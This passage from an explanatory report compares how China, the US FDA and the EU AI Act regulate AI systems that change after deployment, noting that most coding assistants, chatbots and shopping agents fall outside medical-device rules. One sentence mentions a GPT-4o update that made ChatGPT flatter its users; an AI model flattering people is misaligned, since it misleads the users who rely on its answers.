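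China is stricter. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, it does not allow medical devices to adapt while in use. A device retrained on new data needs a new regulatory review if its performance changes by a statistically significant amount, apparently even if it improves.

### Agents outside both sets of rules

Most coding assistants, general chatbots and shopping agents fall outside both sets of rules. The FDA can regulate only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists exclusions even within health care, such as software for hospital administration or for encouraging a healthy lifestyle. In the EU, a system's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk, so the same language model could power an unregulated furniture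 agent and a high-risk hiring agent.

Neither Cursor's updates every five hours nor the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would therefore need approval under these rules. Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Unlike Article 15(4), it has no clause on feedback loops.

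The main changes of 2026 do not seem to close this gap. In Cooley's summary, the EU amendment delays deadlines, prohibits more practices, clarifies the law's scope and simplifies its rules. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's latest guidance on wellness products and software that supports clinical decisions as somewhat deregulatory.

A chatbot can still come under FDA rules if its developer intends it to diagnose or treat patients. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. In March it gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which can speed up review but does not permit a company to sell the product.
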